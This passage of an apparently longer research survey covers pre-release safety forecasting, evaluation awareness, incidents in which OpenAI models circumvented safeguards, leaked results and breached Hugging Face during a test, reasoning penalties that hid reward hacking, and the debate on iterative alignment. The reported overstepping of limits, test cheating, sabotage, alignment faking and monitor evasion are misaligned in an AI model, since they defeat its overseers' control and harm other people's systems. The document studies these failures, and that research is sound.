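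An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release found no new kind of misbehaviour. To work out what this rules out, the researchers assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour at or above that rate, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. This estimate is more cautious than the rule of three, which assumes that a single case is enough for detection, but it still depends on the audit correctly identifying new misbehaviour.

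The method did much worse at predicting how often calculator hacking would recur. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate had more than tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, whereas the forecast implied a fall of about 85%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated replies. OpenAI had improved the simulation by then, but after such a large underestimate, a simulation with no hacking is weak evidence until the company has checked real conversations.

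### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in replays of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate in replays of GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

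The first ratio compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay is. The second compares simulated replies to new and old traffic, so it measures the effect of changes in what users wrote. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel out.

With a perfectly faithful replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the unfaithful replay must account for a factor of at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging for the method, because developers can fix software more easily than they can foresee what users will write.

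Changes in traffic still matter. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI adjusting the system prompt and other settings during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled openings from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might work better.

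By July 2026, replays of GPT-5.5's own conversations matched its real rates to within a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were still too large to be due to chance. The main advantage of a forecast over an ordinary test score is that it can be checked, but the improvements changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. It promised to make such checks a priority for later models.

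### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to test whether replaying real conversations reduces evaluation awareness. One copy of the model produced the replies, and other copies read the transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. A monitor also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about graders and oversight.

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Contained metagaming |
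|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate |

The ordinary tests included a mathematics competition, programming benchmarks and tests for scheming. The judging copies seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

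This is good evidence that replayed chats do not look like tests to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the unreleased model continues a conversation in which a different model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the change in writing style.

Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several models had produced the original work, so part of the difference may come from Astra rather than the replay. If Astra also suspects tests more often in real use, the replay accurately reflects its behaviour in this respect.

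Tool errors and other surprises seem to cause some of this suspicion. A commenter under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that such events, for example finding that someone has edited a file since the model last read it, have this effect in both real and simulated use. A good replay should therefore provoke some suspicion, about as much as real work does.

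### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text. Replaying an agent's work is harder because it may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. It is often impossible to rebuild all of these systems as they were at the time, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

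Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI staff had done with the coding agent Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original record, so that it could repeat the real response whenever the new model made the same call, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
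- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used no aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

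OpenAI has since used the method before several releases. In July 2026 it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI then monitored real work inside the company and found increases of similar size. This is the best confirmation so far that replay works for agents. However, some of the replayed openings came from staff already using a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on an older model's work.

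OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would engage in serious misbehaviour less often than Sol. On the 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged such behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a fall of 53%. The fall was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, so suspicion of being tested that the models expressed openly does not explain it, though suspicion they did not write down still could.

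The replays also produced specific failures for staff to study. In one, a user asked Astra to deploy urgent changes from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. In another, a user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

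The simulations for Sol and Astra were easier to tell from real work than the 49.5% result suggests. The judge chose the simulated ending as the real one 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for Astra. OpenAI had switched to a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at spotting the difference. OpenAI also warns that its staff's coding poorly represents what customers do, so these forecasts mainly concern risks inside the company.

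### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat contains about a million such conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to release the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

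Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.1 was tested on WildChat conversations, it used its browser as a calculator about as often as in real use, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model. An outsider could have discovered this new fault with only old public conversations and access to the model.

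Auditors usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a reader who sees only the final answer has little chance of knowing that the model was less sure than it sounded.

Forecasts from WildChat are least accurate for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in those six categories as in the rest, though a few extreme ratios probably inflate that figure. The weakness is not surprising, since about two thirds of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello.

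The two researchers also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, the program that simulates risky situations. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about refusals, in which case neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with a different judge hardly changed the order,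 but that judge, o3, was also an OpenAI model.

Public data makes outside auditors less dependent on developers, but they still need access to a model before its release to make a forecast, and someone with private logs has to check whether the forecast was right. The accuracy of forecasts made from WildChat is known only for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI compared the forecasts with its own logs. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to do the same.

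### What a replay can miss

Replay does not solve the problem of rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

A developer could replay a larger share of the conversations that look risky and then correct the estimate for this oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations look risky, and the developer replays 500,000 of them and finds 50 failures, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Since these conversations are 1% of the total, they contribute one failure per million conversations overall. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about one such failure, too few for a reliable estimate. The method works only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky, and Williams and colleagues leave it for future work.

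Replaying a single reply also leaves out how a conversation would have developed. If a new model flatters users more than the old one, users might have responded differently to its earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns. But the forecast for emotional reliance, a harm that tends to build over time, was a third of the real rate.

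The forecasts are also limited by the graders, which are the same before and after release. If they cannot detect a behaviour, both its forecast rate and its apparent real rate will be zero, and the forecast will look perfect. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested how well its monitor for coding agents would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour. It removed the description of each category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least the middle severity level, but it rated fewer than half as serious. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated serious, so they would have missed many of the serious cases rated lower. OpenAI was developing extra checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

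Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought to reveal what it is doing. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating reasoning, and when told to evade monitors it sometimes succeeds. Part of the 53% fall in serious flags could therefore be due to less revealing reasoning rather than better conduct. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning. Subtler misconduct, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, is much harder to distinguish from an honest mistake.

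Finally, old conversations contain only what people asked of old models. When a model gains a new tool or can work alone for much longer, users give it tasks that no earlier conversation includes, and replaying more old conversations will not show how it handles them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results, which come from successive models in one series, are not evidence that the method would still work after such a large increase in abilities.

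## 2026: failures found in limited use, and whether repairs remove them

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a research model that could work alone for much longer than any earlier model. It soon misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains what went wrong, what the company repaired, and why it let staff use the model again. Other findings from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether such repairs remove a fault or only the signs that exposed it.

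### What staff use revealed

The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had built it to keep pursuing a goal through many failed attempts. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes succeeded in acting outside its restrictions.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to report results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them publicly on GitHub, although its environment was supposed to block outside access. The disclosure did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and six later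 record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model got around it and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approves or blocks one action at a time was poorly suited to stopping the whole sequence.

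The conflicting instructions partly excuse the GitHub submission, but not the decision to get past a restriction. Nobody had asked for the second action. Both are misalignment as defined here, though the model seems to have been trying to finish its task and did not hide its methods.

If a model keeps trying when it meets obstacles, a fault that is rare at each obstacle can become common over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each obstacle. It would overstep in about 1% of tests with ten obstacles, but in about 63% of tasks with 1,000 obstacles (1 − 0.999^1,000). The real chance probably changes during a task, because a model can learn from each failure what a safeguard blocks. Even so, a test designed for shorter tasks could give a good result for a model that often misbehaves in longer ones.

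### Four repairs and a replay

OpenAI paused staff access and made four changes:

1. It turned the failures into new tests that were closer to real tasks in length and variety.
2. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions in pursuit of a user's goal. For example, OpenAI's models had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training this ability kept the model aligned for longer.
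3. It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.
4. It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including any interventions by the monitor.

Only the extra training changed the model itself. The monitor and the better displays help people catch misbehaviour.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. Some of the missed actions were still worrying. In one case, the model explored other computers without good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because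 the command timed out.

The company published no figures for this test, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, partly because staff could not reconstruct each situation perfectly. The replay also used only failures staff already knew about. The replay is reasonable evidence that the new monitor would have caught most of the original incidents, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of failure.

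OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It did not say how many sessions this covered, so outsiders cannot work out how rare serious circumvention must now be.

### Harm during testing

On 21 July, the day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were taking a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to have no internet access. Without human direction, they got out of the test environment, looked for the test's answers elsewhere, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive,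 Clément Delangue, called it an "attack unlike anything we've seen before" (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*).

The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so the harm occurred without any release. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would not have prevented this, because the testing itself was dangerous.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. Increasingly complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the rewards had reinforced it. The test then increased the incentive to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up.

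OpenAI had also left several safeguards out of the test environment, including the monitors that check a model's chain of thought. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Some staff had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant they were. In 2022, a user in India complained to Microsoft about "Sidney", and that warning also failed to reach the right people.

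After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This benefits customers, who use the model under those conditions, but the model still had the tendency when it ran without them.

Other developers' models also cheat. According to Axios, UK AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards, whereas OpenAI's long-running model had told its user that it was getting around a safeguard.

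### Catching attempts without removing the motive

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing its failures candidly, but argued that the repairs left the main problem in place because the model still attempts misaligned actions, even though the new safeguards catch most of them. He had hoped to read that the repaired model rarely attempted them. OpenAI reported how well the safeguards caught such actions in the replay, but not whether the model attempted fewer of them.

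Thezvi also doubts that forgotten instructions were the cause. A model that explains to its user how it is getting around a safeguard has not forgotten it. A better explanation is that the goal of finishing the task outweighed the instructions. If so, better memory would help somewhat, but a more capable model with the same priorities would find gaps in the safeguards that the current one cannot. It might also stop reporting what it had done, and developers would lose warnings they rely on.

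On this view, iterative deployment works if developers use each failure to find and fix the underlying problem. If they only patch one symptom after another, they are "sitting on a time bomb". Thezvi suggests that when such failures are frequent, the right response may be to abandon the training run and start again, but concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard.

OpenAI argues that because testing has limits, a developer also needs limited release, close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. It calls this layered approach defence in depth. If one layer misses a failure, another may catch it. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of such actions get past all three.

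The Hugging Face incident shows how that assumption can fail, because the test environment lacked several safeguards at once. If all three safeguards in the example were absent for 5% of a model's work, about 5.1% of dangerous actions would get through, roughly 50 times as many as when all three are always in place. A model that learns what its safeguards miss could also make them fail together. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tool-based training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which should close part of this gap.

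The two sides partly agree. Thezvi accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, provided that the model inside it is plausibly aligned. OpenAI is also trying to change how its models behave. It has expanded training that rewards them for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. They disagree mainly about how much evidence a developer should have that a model has changed before letting people use it again.

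### A penalty that changed the wording

Training can also make a fault harder to see. If a grader reads a model's reasoning and penalises any mention of taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

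| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that looked only for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the solutions got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. The other 80 were still mentioned in some way, so reading the reasoning remained useful, but it revealed a smaller share of the hacks.

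Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and there mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

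OpenAI had earlier produced the same effect on purpose in an experiment. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes how researchers rewarded a model for hacking but punished it for reasoning openly about hacks, and how the model learned to hack in ways its monitors missed.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI later discovered that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake by searching earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning was exposed in 8% of training episodes.

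OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had little effect on how well people could monitor its models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that did not. OpenAI's score for how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected.

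The difference from Google's result is not surprising, because Google's run penalised the reasoning for shortcuts, while OpenAI's graders gave nearly the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning.

Redwood Research nevertheless shows how a serious fault could go undetected while the monitoring score stayed steady. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. The monitoring score would not change, because the model's reasoning about other things would stay the same.

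In this scenario, the grader would penalise such remarks in only 15 of every million training episodes. But this could still matter because frontier training is so extensive. Redwood Research guesses the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case about 150 million tokens would have trained the model to keep quiet about its goal.

The review puts the probability at about 3% that the training led the models to suppress misaligned goals or other worrying remarks, and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. Even if the training did have this effect, a monitor could probably still detect a harmful action from the reasoning that led to it. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit those goals.

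OpenAI had also run experiments to see how much grading it takes to change what a model writes. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the grading did not change the properties OpenAI measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded. Rare remarks about misaligned goals might disappear with less grading, and Redwood Research recommends testing for that directly.

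Learning during training not to mention something differs from hiding it deliberately. OpenAI warns that if models could reshape their reasoning when they know someone is watching, tests might overstate how aligned they are. The Decoder reports that researchers measured this ability with more than 14,000 tasks, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does much better at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A low score also doesn't rule out what happened in Google's training run, where the penalty reduced the mentions without anyone telling the model to hide them.

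### A repair that worked only in chat

A fault can also survive in situations that the repair did not cover. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments, taken from Anthropic's production training, where those methods worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

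The model also began to misbehave in ways its training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on prompts that resembled chat conversations. This made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks. Someone who tested the model only by talking to it would have concluded that the repair had worked. The model had learned to behave better in the kind of situation the training covered, and this did not fully carry over to other kinds. The model did not need a plan to deceive anyone to produce these results.

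Three remedies were effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that particular setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on the programming tasks more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

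Anthropic deliberately gave the model information about cheating and chose environments where cheating would work, so the study does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But it is evidence that a model can pass a standard test after a standard repair and still behave unsafely in agent tasks.

OpenAI reports a more encouraging result from its work on the long-running model. When a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in production. This is compatible with Anthropic's study, because Anthropic's unsuccessful repair used chats to correct a fault that also appeared in agent tasks, whereas OpenAI built its tests from the agent tasks where the failures had occurred. A repair is more likely to carry over to real use if it is developed in situations that resemble real use.

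But OpenAI gave no rates for this improvement. It also introduced its new monitor at about the same time as the extra training, so it is hard to tell how much safer the model itself became.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that improvement on incident-based tests can be real but incomplete. Astra never attacked the bait in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, but it sometimes attacked outside targets in UK AISI's simulated challenges. Its perfect result on OpenAI's test clearly did not mean that the general tendency had gone. However, the two tests differ in several ways, so these results do not prove that Astra's training taught it to avoid only one kind of bait.

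Faults can also return in a later model, as calculator hacking did in GPT-5.4.

### How to tell a removed fault from a hidden one

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued on theoretical grounds that training against visible problems tends to leave the hidden ones. Whether this happened in a particular repair is partly an empirical question, because different outcomes of a repair predict different test results:

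| What testers measure | Fault removed | Fault hidden | Fault only blocked by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the situations used for the repair | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Attempts in new situations with a similar temptation | Rare | More common | Common |
| Attempts when the model believes nobody is watching | Rare | May be more common | Common |

A useful test would therefore count attempts, whether or not a safeguard stopped them. Before starting the repair, the developer would collect many situations that provoke the fault and keep some out of training. Those held back should include different tools and kinds of task. After the repair, testers would run the old and new models on both sets with the usual safeguards turned off. They would vary whether the model had reason to think someone was watching, and would judge each model by what it did to the simulated files and systems,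 since its reasoning might leave out the important part.

Suppose the old model misbehaved in 10% of runs, both in the situations used for the repair and in a separate set, and the repaired model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs in the situations used for the repair. If its rate on the separate set is also about 0.1%, even when the model believes nobody is watching, the repair has probably removed the fault or made it much rarer. If the rate on the separate set is 8%, the repair was narrow. If the rate is 0.1% when the model believes someone is watching but 8% when it does not, the fault is hidden in the more dangerous sense, because the model is adjusting its behaviour to the observer.

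Testers should first check that the method can detect hidden faults. They could try it on models like Anthropic's, which behaved well in chat but not as an agent, or Google's, which learned to mention its shortcuts less often. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes other suitable models, which learned to behave safely in test-like settings and unsafely elsewhere. If the method finds no fault in these models, it cannot show that a repair has worked.

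Such a test would be difficult to run safely. Turning off the usual safeguards helped make the Hugging Face incident possible, so testers would need simulated tools and an environment with no route to real systems. But the simulation must be realistic enough that the model does not recognise it as a test. Outside testers often have little time for this. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that the time for testing a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

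The test would also cover only faults that someone has already noticed and knows how to provoke. If the model in Redwood Research's scenario had stopped mentioning its goal before anyone read about it, nobody would know which situations to set aside.

Cheating seems to be becoming less common. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report which found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. A successful repair would lower the rate of cheating in tests, but the rate could also have fallen because some of the cheating has become harder to detect.

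## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over getting alignment right the first time

When a repair fails, a developer can try another, as long as people can recover from the failure. Microsoft could shorten Bing Chat's conversations, and OpenAI could withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether trial and error can also make far more capable models safe, or whether at some level of capability people could not recover from even a single failure.

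### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is an edited copy of that list. Its argument about trial and error has four premises:

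1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned model would kill everyone.
2. Nobody can learn from that failure, because nobody is left to try again.
3. Developers must therefore work out how to align models while a misaligned one is still too weak to do this.
4. Conditions above that level differ greatly from those below it. A more capable model has new options and new ways of thinking, and some faults appear only then.

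It follows that methods tested only in safe conditions must work in dangerous ones the first time.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from earlier failures, and the list says that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. He would also settle for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

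The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky's main example is a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which it can do only once it is capable enough. Lacking better information, he assumes that this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late. About half of the alignment problems of a vastly superhuman AI would then first appear after deception does, when the model may already be deceiving its developers.

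Developers could try to provoke problems in a laboratory before they would otherwise appear, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked later. Yudkowsky expects that training a weak model not to seize power in a toy setting would produce only local patches, which would break in a far more capable model.

Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of human history their desires served that end well enough. Then technology advanced quickly, and people invented contraception. He takes this as a warning that a trained system's aims can suddenly diverge from its training after matching it for a long time. However, human evolution is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can observe the effects of their training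 and change it.

Yudkowsky also expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so one careful company could not solve the problem by keeping its own models weak.

### Wentworth's argument

Trial and error can also fail long before any model is that dangerous. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and keep working on them, so the cases to worry about are those where this process fails. A sudden jump in capability or a deceptive model could make it fail, but Wentworth describes three causes that require neither.

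Wentworth argues that RLHF hides problems because it rewards whatever looks good to a human rater. It fixes some faults, but those that remain are the ones people tend to overlook. The same thing happens if a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and it fails silently. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning closely resembles this case, because it reduced mentions of shortcuts without reducing the shortcuts themselves.

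People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, but nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentions it. Asking a second AI for advice helps only if the user can tell good advice from bad. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell which adviser was right if one said a strange powder would explode and the other said it gave visions. Slow harms are also hard to find. No short laboratory test of leaded petrol could have revealed what it did to people over decades.

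In other cases nobody can measure the goal. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants. OpenAI had a simpler version of this problem with GPT-4o, when it used thumbs-up ratings as a sign of what was good for users.

OpenAI and Google discovered their mistakes only because they had another way to see the problem. OpenAI had testers' impressions and users' complaints, and Google had a comparison run. Wentworth's argument applies most strongly where no second measure exists. Failures there would also be missing from any record of known incidents, so the record cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

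A critic replied under the essay that Wentworth had set up a false choice between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. The critic argued that trial and error works to varying degrees. RLHF removes some problems and hides others, and survival depends on whether the overall improvement is large enough. In the intermediate cases, the critic said, more research could determine the outcome.

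Wentworth answered that companies already do a great deal of trial and error in the ordinary course of business, as customers complain, engineers fix faults and hired testers look for problems. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if all this fell just short of what was needed and a little more research of the same kind were enough. He also put the probability that trial and error would fail to align AGI close to 1.

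The evidence on repairs fits the critic's description better. Inoculation prompting, for example, removed most but not all of the wider misalignment in Anthropic's experiment. However, partial success does not show how high the threshold is. If it is very high, Wentworth could be right about the outcome despite being wrong about how iteration works.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, accepted much of Yudkowsky's case in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He writes that AI systems could plausibly seize power in an abrupt coup, and that people may not agree there is a serious danger until it is upon them.

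Christiano's first objection was that Yudkowsky often confuses two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For instance, researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and set standards, which they cannot yet meet, for understanding a model's internals.

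Christiano thought the difficulty was instead that AI companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. In most other fields, a product does not work until its makers solve the underlying problem. He thought this difference made alignment vastly harder for institutions to solve but not much harder as a scientific problem.

A reader disagreed, arguing that nobody could sell a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports both sides. As the reader would expect, misbehaviour made the model unfit for use until the company acted. But OpenAI restored access after showing that its safeguards caught most of the bad actions, and it published no evidence that the model attempted fewer of them.

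Taken literally, the charge of confusion is unfair to the list, which states outright that people can learn from weaker systems. The real disagreement is about how much that learning is worth. Christiano gave several reasons to value it more highly:

- Developers train models continuously as they become more capable, so no method has to survive one enormous jump.
- Researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. If they solve it, they can then see the other problems. If they don't, the other problems hardly matter.
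- AI systems will be able to speed up alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous.
- Animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. People bred for friendliness would probably remain friendly well beyond today's range of human ability.

Each of these supports the view that something can be learned, but the second depends on whether researchers can recognise deceptive models when they have them. That condition became a central point in the later debate.

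### When a try becomes critical

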